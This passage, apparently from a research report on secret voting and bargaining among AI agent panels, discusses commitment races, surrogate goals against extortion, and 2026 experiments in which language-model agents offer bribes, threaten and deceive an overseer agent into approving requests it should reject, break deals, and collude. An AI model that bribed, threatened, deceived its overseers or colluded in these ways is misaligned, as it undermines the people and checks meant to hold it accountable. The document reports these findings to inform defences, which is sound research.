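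A company that hides its agents' votes may therefore still want to publish how they respond to threats and prove that they follow that policy. The proof only helps if the extorter looks at it. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing a commitment costs even a little, the commitment is worth no more than an invisible one. Suppose the refusal policy costs the department 1 because it occasionally drives away a good supplier. If the supplier's agent were sure that the policy was in place, it would have no reason to bear the cost of checking. The department could then save 1 by dropping the policy unnoticed, so the supplier's agent can't be sure after all.

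In *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014) reply that this argument requires an observer with no doubt about what the other side has done. Real observers usually have some doubt, so they have a reason to look. In their example, one firm can commit to a high output in the hope that its rival will produce less. If players do not choose at random, the firm commits when the rival has at least a three-in-four chance of seeing its choice, but not when the chance is two in three or less. A company could apply this to threats by making its refusal policy very easy to check, for example by attaching proof of the policy to its agents' first message to any supplier.

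### The race to commit first

The payoffs above also reward whichever side commits first. If the legal agent learns that the supplier has bound itself to delete the records, its best response is to pay. If the supplier's agent first learns that the legal agent is bound to refuse, its best response is to make no threat. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences therefore have a reason to commit early, before they have thought carefully. The advantage depends on the order in which agents learn of each other's commitments, which may differ from the order in which they make them.

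If both sides commit without knowing about each other, the supplier loses 5 and the department loses 40. Kokotajlo gives the example of two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies but disagree slightly about which demands count as bullying. When they meet, their commitments lock them into a war.

A delay in verification can have the same result. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that, before either can see what the other has done, each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource. Each could instead promise to back down if the demands clashed, but then the other might exploit that promise by demanding more. Such clashes would be less likely if verification were fast, or if an agent adopted and published a refusal policy before first meeting a supplier.

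A refusal policy also needs a definition of a threat. "Renew the contract or lose your discount" might be extortion or an ordinary offer, and an agent that refused all such terms would lose good deals. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann considers it quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade. He also warns that extorters might punish agents for adopting such policies, to discourage others from doing the same. He does not think this rules the policies out, but it led him to look for a defence that leaves extorters no worse off.

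### Giving the extorter a harmless target

That defence is a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that a principal gives an agent so that extorters will threaten it instead of something the principal cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term the following year. In Baumann's example, Alice fears being killed by an extorter, so she makes herself care just as much about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extorter can then threaten to make the sphere instead of killing her, and if she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, she survives.

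In the purchasing example, the legal department could give its agent a surrogate goal by making it treat a threat by the supplier to burn 5 of its own money as seriously as a threat to delete the records. Suppose the agent gives in to either threat 60% of the time and pays 30. The supplier then earns an average of 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 5 = 16 from either threat. The department loses an average of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34 if the supplier threatens the records, but only 0.6 × 30 = 18 if it threatens to burn money. The surrogate goal doesn't stop the extortion, but it spares the department the damage when the agent refuses and the supplier burns money instead of deleting the records.

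The supplier also needs a reason to prefer the harmless threat. DiGiovanni suggests that the agent respond to the harmless threat as it would to an ordinary threat that was slightly more expensive to carry out. Both sides then do better, however aggressively they bargain. Researchers call such a change a *safe Pareto improvement*.

Surrogate goals fail if the extorter doesn't know about them. The supplier would still threaten the records, and the department would lose 34 on average. Baumann points out that the extorter chooses its target based on what it believes the agent cares about. Once Alice has changed her goals, she has a reason to keep quiet about the sphere, because extorters who hear about it may threaten to make one. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce a surrogate goal before adopting it.

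An agent's behaviour is poor evidence that it has a surrogate goal. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that observers usually infer an agent's goals from its actions, but an agent should ideally devote no resources to its surrogate goal. The supplier's agent would see the legal agent protect its records every day but never see it try to stop anyone from burning money. Baumann suggests building AI systems whose goals are transparent to everyone. A department that used a surrogate goal would therefore want its agent's program to be readable, at least in this respect.

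The extorter may also know things the agent's designers do not. If the supplier loses only 2 by deleting the records, it will prefer that threat to burning 5. The designers could make the agent give in to threats to burn smaller sums, but that would make extortion cheaper. DiGiovanni raises the concern that agents might make higher demands if they expected conflict to do less harm, which would give the other side reason to reject the arrangement.

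### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can be made to treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. Secret voting would not help the owner, because the company can see whether he has bought the listing.

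The researchers compared four methods:

- *Prompting.* The model receives an explanation of surrogate goals and an instruction to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning.* Further training teaches the model to respond to threats to burn money as it previously responded to ordinary threats.
- *Three steps.* One prompt asks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If it does, a second prompt rewrites this as an ordinary threat. A third asks for a response to the rewritten scenario without mentioning surrogate goals.
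- *Three steps with fine-tuning.* This is the same, except that the researchers train the model to do the rewriting.

They ran each scenario 20 times and compared how often the model gave in to threats to burn money under each method with how often the original model gave in to ordinary threats. Fine-tuning matched the original rate most closely, the three-step method was a close second, and prompting did much worse. The ranking was the same for every model they compared. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, which left only 55 of the 101 scenarios for its three-step test.

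The researchers also checked for side effects, using 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning but nobody made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1–5%, depending on the model. Prompting changed it by just over 5% when models could reason before answering and by more than 10% when they could not. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. The three-step method offered the best balance because it changes a model's behaviour only when it detects the relevant kind of threat.

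In preliminary tests without a surrogate goal, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues added instructions to prevent this, because otherwise they could not have told whether a model had adopted the surrogate goal. Their models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations old. The experiments tested only the target's responses. No extorter had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, so it is unknown whether real threats would move to the harmless target.

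### Extortion without an announced threat

An extorter that deals with the same target repeatedly may not need to announce a threat. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can secure an unfair share just by how it responds to the other's moves. In their main example, each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

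Suppose the extorter, X, chooses its move at random, with the following probabilities:

| Previous round | Chance that X cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the target cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the target does, the long-run averages then satisfy

X's average − 1 = 3 × (target's average − 1).

X's gain over mutual defection is always three times the target's. If the target always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. The target gets 3 × 7/11, or about 1.91 per round, and X gets 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or about 3.73. If the target always defects, both end up with 1 per round. The target therefore does best by always cooperating, and Press and Dyson proved that remembering more of the past would give it no advantage.

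X could choose a factor other than 3. With a higher factor, X takes more from the target but leaves it less reason to cooperate. A target that expects X to adapt might refuse to cooperate until X lowers the factor, lowering both their payoffs in the meantime. But if X's strategy is fixed, refusing won't lower the factor. An extorter would therefore be in a stronger position if it could prove that its program would never change, just as it would be when making a single threat.

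Laboratory evidence on people is mixed. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* paired people with computer opponents. Extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. An earlier experiment found generosity more profitable than extortion in the long run. People may resist a machine less because they don't expect it to relent. If so, openly automated agents could extort people more successfully than humans could.

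### When the extorter misreads moves

X's strategy depends on seeing what the target did. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) proves that when each player sees only a signal of the other's move, and that signal is sometimes wrong, X can no longer guarantee itself a payoff at least as high as the target's.

The reason is that the original strategy requires X never to cooperate after both players have defected. If X can mistake cooperation for defection and vice versa, it can follow this rule only by never cooperating after it has defected, whatever it sees. But then it can't sometimes cooperate after defecting against a cooperative target, which it must do to give the target enough reason to cooperate.

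A weaker form of extortion survives. X can still make its gains three times the target's, but it has to measure them from a baseline above 1. If X misreads one move in ten, and the average payoff for each pair of moves stays the same, Hao and colleagues' equations put the lowest possible baseline at about 1.44. The averages, X's first, are then:

| | Target always cooperates | Target always defects |
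|---|---|---|
| **No errors** | 3.73, 1.91 | 1, 1 |
| **One move in ten misread** | 3.57, 2.15 | 0.93, 1.27 |

The errors barely reduce X's payoff if the target cooperates. But if the target resists, X now does worse than the target, so extortion is riskier.

With enough errors, extortion becomes impossible. For these payoffs, a factor of 3 is impossible if X misreads more than one move in six, and every factor is impossible if X misreads more than two in seven, or about 29%. A supplier that can only guess the legal agent's vote from whether the purchase went ahead is wrong 34% of the time if the other six agents are equally likely to vote either way. If the two played this game repeatedly, with approval as the agent's cooperative move, publishing only the decision would prevent this kind of extortion. But if the supplier expected the other six votes to split evenly and could predict each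 with 90% confidence, it would misread the legal agent's vote only 20% of the time, making extortion possible again at factors above about 4.6.

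## What have experiments with AI agents found about bribes, threats and disclosure?

The earlier calculations of bribe and threat prices assume a target that weighs gains against losses. An agent run by a language model might instead obey a threat that nobody can enforce, or refuse a bribe it could safely take. In 2026 several research groups observed how such agents responded to payments, threats and published records, though none tested receipt-freeness directly.

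### Paying the agent that sets the fines

In *When Transparency Backfires*, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) ran 4,320 games with five agents each. In each of 15 rounds, every agent received 10 points and decided how many to put into a shared project. The game multiplied the total and divided it equally among the five. One agent was the leader throughout and could fine the other four, and in many games they could pay the leader. All the agents in a game ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

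At the middle of the three rates tested, each point put into the project returns half a point to every agent. A member who contributes 10 points gets 5 back and so loses 5, while the group gains 15. Members therefore earn most by keeping their points, unless the leader fines them more than 5 for contributing nothing.

In some of the games, members could also offer the leader points, with a short note. The leader could accept the points and still impose a fine, and it lost nothing by fining.

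GPT-5.6 Luna leaders gave smaller fines to free riders who offered to pay them. Leaders told only to maximise their own earnings fined free riders an average of 7.7 points when they offered nothing and 1.8 when they offered something. In the example, a free rider who pays one point and then a fine of 1.8 loses 2.8, which is less than the 5 it would lose by contributing. Telling leaders to put the group's earnings first lowered fines, but free riders who offered nothing still paid more (2.3 points) than those who offered something (0.7). Members chose whether to make an offer, so the two groups of free riders may have differed in other ways.

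The leader set the fine after taking the money, so it could have cheated the briber. But the briber always saw its own fine, which showed whether the bribe had worked, and it could stop paying in the next round. No secrecy rule could have hidden the fine from the member who had to pay it. When an offer went unpunished under a self-interested leader, the member offered again and contributed nothing in about 75% of cases. When the leader declined an offer, the member's next contribution rose by an average of 2.9 points.

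Claude Haiku 5.5 members hardly ever offered a bribe, and the few who did got no comparable leniency. Even so, allowing payments cut group earnings by 11.5% when leaders were self-interested and there was no public record, because members contributed less and leaders fined them more.

### Making the payments public

In half of the games, everybody saw a record of past contributions, offers to the leader, and the leader's answers and fines. Leaders saw every member's contribution in all games. Disclosure therefore changed what members knew about one another, but the leader and the briber learned almost nothing new from it about their own bargain.

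With self-interested GPT-5.6 Luna leaders, allowing payments to the leader lowered group earnings by 8.4% without disclosure and by 20.2% with it. Groups earned slightly more with disclosure than without it when payments were impossible (98.4 points per round versus 92.5), but slightly less when payments were possible (78.5 versus 84.7). The drop with disclosure is therefore larger partly because those groups earned more to begin with.

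Baltaji and Varshney also tried a scripted briber, a member that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point in every round. The table compares group earnings with and without disclosure. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Leader's instructions | Payments allowed | Payments allowed, with scripted briber |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | Own earnings only | −7.3%* | −15.2%* |
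| | Own and group earnings | −1.5% | −12.4%* |
| | Group earnings first | −2.0% | −3.5% |
| **Claude Haiku 5.5** | Own earnings only | +3.7% | −4.5%* |
| | Own and group earnings | +0.8% | −6.1%* |
| | Group earnings first | +9.1%* | −8.6%* |

The paper makes 36 comparisons of group earnings, so one or two could be significant at the 5% level by chance. The results without the scripted briber are weak by that standard and include both rises and falls. The two large falls for GPT-5.6 Luna in the last column are very unlikely to be due to chance.

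In those two cases, members who could see the scripted briber contributed about half as much as members who could not. Their own offers to the leader, which had been tiny, rose at least ninefold. Baltaji and Varshney suggest that disclosure exposed both the corruption and the leader's failure to stop it. Making bribes public can evidently encourage more of them. Disclosure also gave the members no remedy, because they could not replace or punish the leader.

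The experiment disclosed contributions, payments and fines together, so it cannot show which disclosure caused the harm. Baltaji and Varshney also cite work by Paglieri and colleagues, who found that open channels in large groups of research agents helped cheating spread but also let honest agents detect fraud and organise against it. If the company in the purchasing example published every credit a supplier had paid to a department, other departments might learn what suppliers would pay for their votes. The result might be better if the company also cancelled any purchase that such a credit had influenced.

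### Threats against an overseer

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent could pressure another into approving something it should reject. The second agent, an overseer, checked requests against a written policy and had grounds to refuse every one. The requests concerned data protection, software code and a research report. In some runs, the researchers told the requesting agent to use threats and gave it the means to carry them out. In the comparison runs, it only made the request.

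Threats raised the approval rate by about 15 percentage points in runs where the attacker attempted them. The rise was about 6 points across all runs where the researchers told the attacker to use threats, whether or not it did. Much of the gap comes from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused to make threats in 95% of its runs.

Attempted threats raised approval by around 30 points in the reviews of code and of the research report, but had no detectable effect in the data-protection reviews.

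There are three reasons to think these figures overstate the effect of the threats themselves. First, a comparison run ended with the overseer's first decision, whereas an attacker using threats could try again after a rejection, which gave the overseer more chances to approve. Second, runs in which an attacker chose to make threats may differ from the rest in other ways. An estimate that avoids this second problem puts the effect of an attempt at 6 to 10 points. Third, attackers who made threats usually argued their case as well, and 42% of the runs contained a false claim.

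The attackers that threatened most did not win the most approvals. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in almost none, yet overseers approved 18% of the requests from each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 made threats in every run and won approval in 13% and 12% of them, respectively.

No overseer gave the threat as its reason for approving a request. When overseers rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the threat 80% of the time, and 77% of the time they said it had no bearing on their decision. Smith and colleagues offer two explanations for why no overseer cited the threat when approving. The arguments alone may have persuaded the overseer, or they may have given it a respectable reason for giving in to the threat. The transcripts cannot show which explanation is correct, because a model's stated reasons may differ from its actual ones.

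The overseer's decision was never secret in these experiments. Secrecy would have kept attackers from learning that a threat had failed and that they should press harder, but it would not have stopped them from lying, which was the most effective method. Telling the attacker to deceive the overseer raised approval by 31 points, compared with 19 points for telling it to persuade. Receipt-freeness protects against bribes and threats, but a supplier that gets the legal agent to believe something false about a contract doesn't need proof of the vote, because the agent then has its own reason to approve.

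Two agents also negotiated the time of a meeting on behalf of different people. An attacker that used threats got its preferred time in 53.5% of runs, against 2.7% in the comparison runs. In 44.7% of runs the agents did not agree on a time, mostly when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target. Secrecy could not help here either, because the attacker has to know when the meeting is.

### Private deals before an election

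Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, let agents elect a manager from among the agents to reward and punish them. Five agents played a similar contribution game for 20 rounds and voted every five rounds. Before each vote, candidates could send private messages to individual voters. The researchers tested six models and counted messages that offered something in return for support.

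When the manager earned no salary, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen Plus made such offers. With a salary of five points per round, three more models did too. The table gives the number of offers per 100 agent-rounds, where an agent-round is one agent playing one round.

| Model | No salary | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
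| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

These counts probably include some harmless messages. In one message that the researchers classified as a deal, an agent offered to contribute 10 points if the other agent did the same. The researchers had not yet checked the categories against human judgement, and they ran each condition only five times.

Both sides kept their word in only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from vote to reward. The voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%. This is roughly what the bribery table predicts when neither side can make its own move depend on the other's. The result also matters for secret ballots, because few people in the British mock election took the buyer's money and still voted as they liked. Some language models may be more likely than people to break their word, although the game did not show whether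 the agents did so on purpose or lost track of what they had promised.

Seyedin and colleagues compared visible punishments with invisible ones, though not public votes with secret ones, and openness seemed to help. When everybody could see whom the manager had punished and why, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok never misstated in their messages what they would contribute. When the manager punished anonymously, they did so in 2.0% to 4.3% of their messages. Qwen misled the others in about 21% of messages either way.

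The differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error. If they are real, they need not contradict Baltaji and Varshney, because publishing bribes and fines shows whether bribes are punished, and so whether the rules apply to everyone.

### Hiding histories and names

Baltaji and Varshney report that *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) found less collusion when agents could see less of their earlier dealings. This fits the evidence from cartels, whose members need to know about past cheating to punish it.

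The experiments give little sign that shorter histories also harm honest cooperation, though the same reasoning suggests they might. Baltaji and Varshney also cite a 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues in which a longer memory of past rounds eroded cooperation in social dilemmas, games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Language models may handle long records badly, or they may keep retaliating for old defections. If either is true, a company could limit its agents' memories of one another without losing much honest cooperation. However, these studies used different games and models, and none measured collusion and cooperation together.

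A system can also hide an agent's identity. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026), in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, put 9 to 25 agents from several model families into groups that had to agree on a common decision. In one task, at least three-quarters of the agents had to vote for the same leader. No agent gained anything from the choice of one leader over another.

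When agents could see which family the others belonged to, the groups split along family lines. Their success rate fell from 96% to 81%, and they used 55% more text to reach a decision. The split followed the labels rather than the models. Factions also formed around false family names and even arbitrary colours when the researchers used those as labels, and they disappeared when there were no labels.

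Seyedin and colleagues also revealed the models' names in some of their games and found no effect. Their mixed groups had an elected manager who could punish, and nearly every agent already contributed, so cooperation had little room to change. The groups that Del Giudice and colleagues studied had no manager and needed near-unanimity, which a faction can easily block.

For the panel of seven, these results suggest that the company should not tell its voting agents which models the others run on. It already has reason to keep this information from suppliers, who might use it to predict the votes, but it can keep a record for itself. Del Giudice and colleagues also recommend this arrangement, but their reason is that whoever runs the system still needs to trace faults to the model that caused them.

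### Agents that can read each other's strategies

Other experiments give agents more information about each other in the hope that they will cooperate. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether language models can tell what a program will do by reading it. The models read 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string lowered its accuracy only to 84%.

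A briber could use such a model to read its target's program. If the model made both kinds of error equally often, p would be 0.88 and q would be 0.12, giving a distinguishing advantage of 0.76. A bribe that costs 10 under open voting would then cost about 13. Scrambled code would raise the price only to about 15, so a company could not rely on confusing code to protect its agents. A program written to mislead its reader might do better, but the test did not include any.

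A language model, Kimi K2, then wrote its own programs for repeated games. Each game had ten stages, and before every stage but the first, each side could read the program the other had used in the previous stage. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents.

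Readable code did not guarantee honesty when the researchers simulated a population in which successful types of agent became more common. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either honest or deceptive agents could take over and remain stable. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their score displaced both.

It is also unclear how much reading the opponent's code contributed to cooperation. Programs examined that code most in the first stage and much less later, when agents had a history of play to use. The study had no condition with hidden code, so repeated play alone might have produced the same cooperation.

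*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaced programs with strategies written in plain English. One player, the dictator, has 60 points and either shares them equally or takes them all. Before deciding, the dictator reads the other player's strategy. A language model acts as judge and works out what the dictator's strategy implies in that case. Every strategy is paired with every other in both roles.

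In the ordinary version of this game, a dictator always gains more by taking, because the other player can do nothing about it. When strategies are readable, a player that takes from everyone will meet dictators that can see this and take from it. Glass assumes that extra points are worth less the more a player has. With these numbers, receiving a share is worth about five times what a dictator loses by sharing, so a player gains by sharing with up to five others if that leads one more dictator to share with it.

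The winner among nine strategies shares only with those that would share with it. The strategy that always shares came eighth, and the one that always takes came last. Half of the other strategies took everything from the one that always shares, much as PrudentBot exploits a program that cooperates with everyone.

The winning rule is circular when it meets itself, as FairBot's is, but no theorem was needed here because the judge decided that both would share. Two other models that judged the same contest agreed with it on at least 96% of decisions.

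In Glass, the judge also carries out each strategy exactly as written, so nobody can publish one strategy and follow another. Real agents would have to arrange a way to verify this. The contest therefore shows how useful readable strategies are if everyone can trust them.

### Contracts and mediators

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. Six language models, instructed to maximise their own points, played four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows how much of the possible gain from full cooperation the agents achieved on average.

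| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One game, nothing added | 7% |
| New partners each round, with each partner's recent record | 32% |
| The same, plus the records of the partner's earlier partners | 23% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for anyone who delegates to it | 70% |
| A contract with payments that depend on what each player does | 80% |

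The extra records in the third arrangement seem to have made things worse, but the margins of error are wide enough that the two reputation results could be the same.

Contracts worked best because they can remove the incentive to defect. In the researchers' Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector give the other player 1.5, both end up with 1.5 in that case. Each player then gets 0.5 more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other does.

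The agents proposed the contracts themselves and voted on which to use. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations that shifted towards the models that earned the most, cooperation rose to nearly 100% under contracts and mediators, but fell to about 2% without any such arrangement. As purely self-interested agents become more capable, they may therefore use these arrangements more and do worse without them.

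The game's software enforced every contract and could detect exactly who had cooperated. Otherwise, a player could have defected and denied it. A contract can also be a bribe. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of one player paying another 5 points to choose an action that it would otherwise avoid and that earns the first player 10. A supplier that pays the legal agent for an approval is making the same kind of contract, so the high success rate in the table is a reason to be wary of contracts as well as a reason to use them.

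Verification doesn't always help, even when nobody is colluding. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied markets in which expert agents could cheat customers who knew less than they did. Making the experts' work verifiable gave them a reason to consider the customer's interests and sometimes improved results, but in many conditions it consistently made results worse. In experiments with people, verifiability has either helped or made no difference. Its effect on language models depended heavily on the market's other rules, so a company can't safely assume that a method that keeps human traders honest will do the same for agents.

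### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have given an AI agent the same bribe or threat and varied only whether the coercer could see the agent's choice. *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) came close. Its agents traded on a simulated market and reported to a manager, but the manager could not see their actions in any run, so the study had no comparison with visible actions. It also concerned dishonest reports rather than bribes. *B-Privacy* includes a vote buyer in a setting where nobody can prove how a ballot was cast, but its voters are mathematical models rather than language models.

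The experiment would be fairly easy to design. The legal agent would vote on a contract that it has good reason to refuse, and its department would lose 10 if it approved. The supplier's agent would offer a payment or threaten a loss, using the same words each time. It would see the vote in one condition, the weak hint from the earlier examples (p = 0.55, q = 0.45) in another, and nothing in the third. In the third condition, the researchers would also have to hide the result from the supplier's agent until after any payment or punishment.

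The incentive model predicts what an agent would do if it cared only about expected money and believed that the supplier would keep its word:

| What the supplier sees | Bribe or penalty of 20 | Bribe or penalty of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| The vote | Obeys | Obeys |
| A weak hint | Refuses | Obeys |
| Nothing | Refuses | Refuses |

Using two amounts makes the test more informative. An agent that responds only to the size of the offer would obey more often in the right-hand column, even when the supplier sees nothing. An agent that never takes bribes would refuse both amounts, with or without secrecy.

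Some further conditions would help to explain the results:

- *No offer.* The researchers need to know how often the agent approves the contract anyway.
- *Arguments without a threat.* Smith and colleagues could not fully separate the two, so this condition would show what the threat adds.
- *A false claim of surveillance.* The supplier's agent would insist that it can see a hidden vote, to test whether the legal agent believes it.
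- *A promise.* The legal agent would first agree to the bribe. If it then obeys when nobody can check, its own honesty is doing the work of a receipt.
- *An honest bargain.* The same three levels of visibility would apply to an agreement that harms nobody, such as sharing disk space, to measure what secrecy costs.

In some runs, the supplier's agent should also be free to decide whether to offer a bribe. Secret ballots are meant to deter vote buyers, but a language model might keep offering bribes even when it couldn't check whether the recipient had complied.

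An experiment would need about 390 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in obedience from 60% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Testing two kinds of pressure, two amounts and three levels of visibility would take 12 conditions, or about 4,700 runs. Baltaji and Varshney ran close to that number of games, and each run would be much shorter than one of theirs.

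## How can useful agreements survive while bribes stay unenforceable?

Suppose the company does buy the software, and the supplier offers to repair any security flaw within thirty days for $2,000. Prompt repairs are worth $3,000 to the company and cost the supplier $1,000, so each side would gain $1,000. But if the supplier can't prove that it made a repair and the company can't check, the supplier does better to take the money and do nothing. The company's purchasing agent expects this and refuses to pay, so complete secrecy would prevent this useful agreement just as it prevents a bribe.

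Agents need proof for conditional commitments and for deliveries that buyers pay for after an inspection. In a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, researchers at Gradient Institute recommend that shared marketplaces provide tools for making enforceable promises, such as programs on a blockchain. They also suggest certificates that reveal only what the other side needs to know, such as that a buyer has enough money, but not how much.

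### Secrets that prevent a bargain

Some bargains fail because one side cannot safely reveal a fact that would make agreement possible. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries close to war over territory. The first country proposes a division without knowing how strong the second country's army is, and if the second rejects the proposal, they fight.

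Suppose the territory is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by going to war, whoever wins. The second country would win 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, so it expects 60 from war if strong and 20 if weak. The first country thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the second is strong. If it offers 60, it always avoids war and keeps 40. If it offers 20, a weak opponent accepts and leaves it 80, while a strong one fights and leaves it 20 on average. The lower offer therefore gives the first country an average of 65 rather than 40, so it makes that offer, and a strong opponent goes to war.

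A strong country could try to prevent this by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover which of its two sites is its weak point. Suppose that in a surprise attack on the weak site, the first country would gain 20 and the strong country would lose 30, while in an attack on the other site, the first country would lose 25. The attack is a bad gamble unless an inspection reveals the weak site, which would make it a sure gain and leave the strong country with 60 − 30 = 30. The strong country does better to keep the inspectors out and fight. The unravelling argument, that everyone with good news reveals it, fails here because the strong country would also reveal its weak point.

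DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. The second country admits inspectors only if the first has verifiably bound itself to offer a strong opponent 70 and not to attack the weak point. If the second country is strong, it then gets 70 instead of 60, and the first gets 30 instead of 20. A supplier could similarly let a customer's agent examine its security tests only if the agent's program would never exploit the flaws it found.

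DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such arrangements. If players can make their moves and disclosures depend on each other's commitments, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect if the others punished it while keeping their secrets. This includes every outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. The secrecy during punishment matters because a player that had already revealed its weak point could not punish anyone.

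They also show how programs could do this by simulating each other. To avoid an endless loop, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. If that probability is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game.

A program's code may contain facts its owner wants to hide. To protect those facts, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents place copies of themselves in a sealed computing environment, where the copies read each other's full code and report back only what each side's commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the environment deletes its contents. In 2023, they considered this degree of transparency beyond existing AI systems, and they warned that agents from different developers might not understand each other's commitments.

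A briber could use conditional disclosure too. The legal agent could reveal its vote only to a supplier whose program was committed to paying for an approval. To allow the repair agreement but not the bribe, the company has to control which facts its agents can prove, and to whom.

### A proof that convinces only one party

The purchasing agent needs to know that the supplier's repair promise is genuine, but outsiders do not. *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) introduced a proof for such cases. The supplier's agent proves the statement "either this promise is ours, or I know the purchasing agent's secret key". The purchasing agent has kept its key secret, so it concludes that the promise is genuine. Nobody else can rule out that the purchasing agent made the proof itself, because it knows the key.

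Anyone could check an ordinary digital signature on the promise, so the supplier instead uses a signature that nobody can check without a further proof from the signer. The designated-verifier proof is that further proof, and only the purchasing agent has reason to believe it.

The method depends on the order of events, as the voting kiosk's credentials did. The prover has to answer a challenge it could not choose.

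1. *Fixing a number.* The supplier's agent picks a random number w and uses the purchasing agent's public key to compute a code that fixes w.
2. *Opening message.* It writes the first part of the proof. It then feeds this and the code into a hash function, a calculation whose output nobody can steer, and gets a number h.
3. *Challenge.* The challenge is h + w. The supplier's agent had to fix w before it could calculate h, so it had no control over the sum.
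4. *Answer.* It uses its own signing key to compute the answer to the challenge, and sends everything to the purchasing agent.
5. *Check.* The purchasing agent confirms that w matches the code and that the answer fits the challenge.

The purchasing agent could forge the whole proof, because its secret key lets it change w afterwards. It would first choose a challenge and construct an opening message and an answer to fit. It would then calculate h and find a new w that matches the code and makes h + w equal the chosen challenge. The result would look exactly like a genuine proof.

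A small example shows how the key makes this possible. Suppose the purchasing agent's public key is 8 and the code for w is the remainder when 2^w × 8^r is divided by 23, where r is another random number. With w = 4 and r = 5, the code is 3. The purchasing agent's secret is that 8 = 2³, so it knows the code depends only on w + 3r, which is 19 here. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so a total of 30 gives the same code. The agent can claim that w was 9 and r was 7, since 9 + 3 × 7 = 30. With keys hundreds of digits long, only the owner of the secret can find a second pair.

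### A repair promise and a rival's bribe

Suppose a rival supplier hopes that slow repairs will drive the company to switch suppliers. It offers the purchasing department a $1,000 credit if the department's agent accepts a promise of repairs within ninety days instead of thirty.

If the supplier uses an ordinary signature, the agent can accept ninety days and forward the signed promise to the rival as a receipt. With a designated-verifier proof, an agent that insisted on thirty days can forge a proof of a ninety-day promise and forward that instead. The rival sees a valid proof either way, so p = q = 1 and no bribe is large enough. The purchasing agent still knows which promise is real because it knows which proof it forged. The rival might eventually learn the terms by watching how long repairs take, so the method works best for terms outsiders cannot observe.

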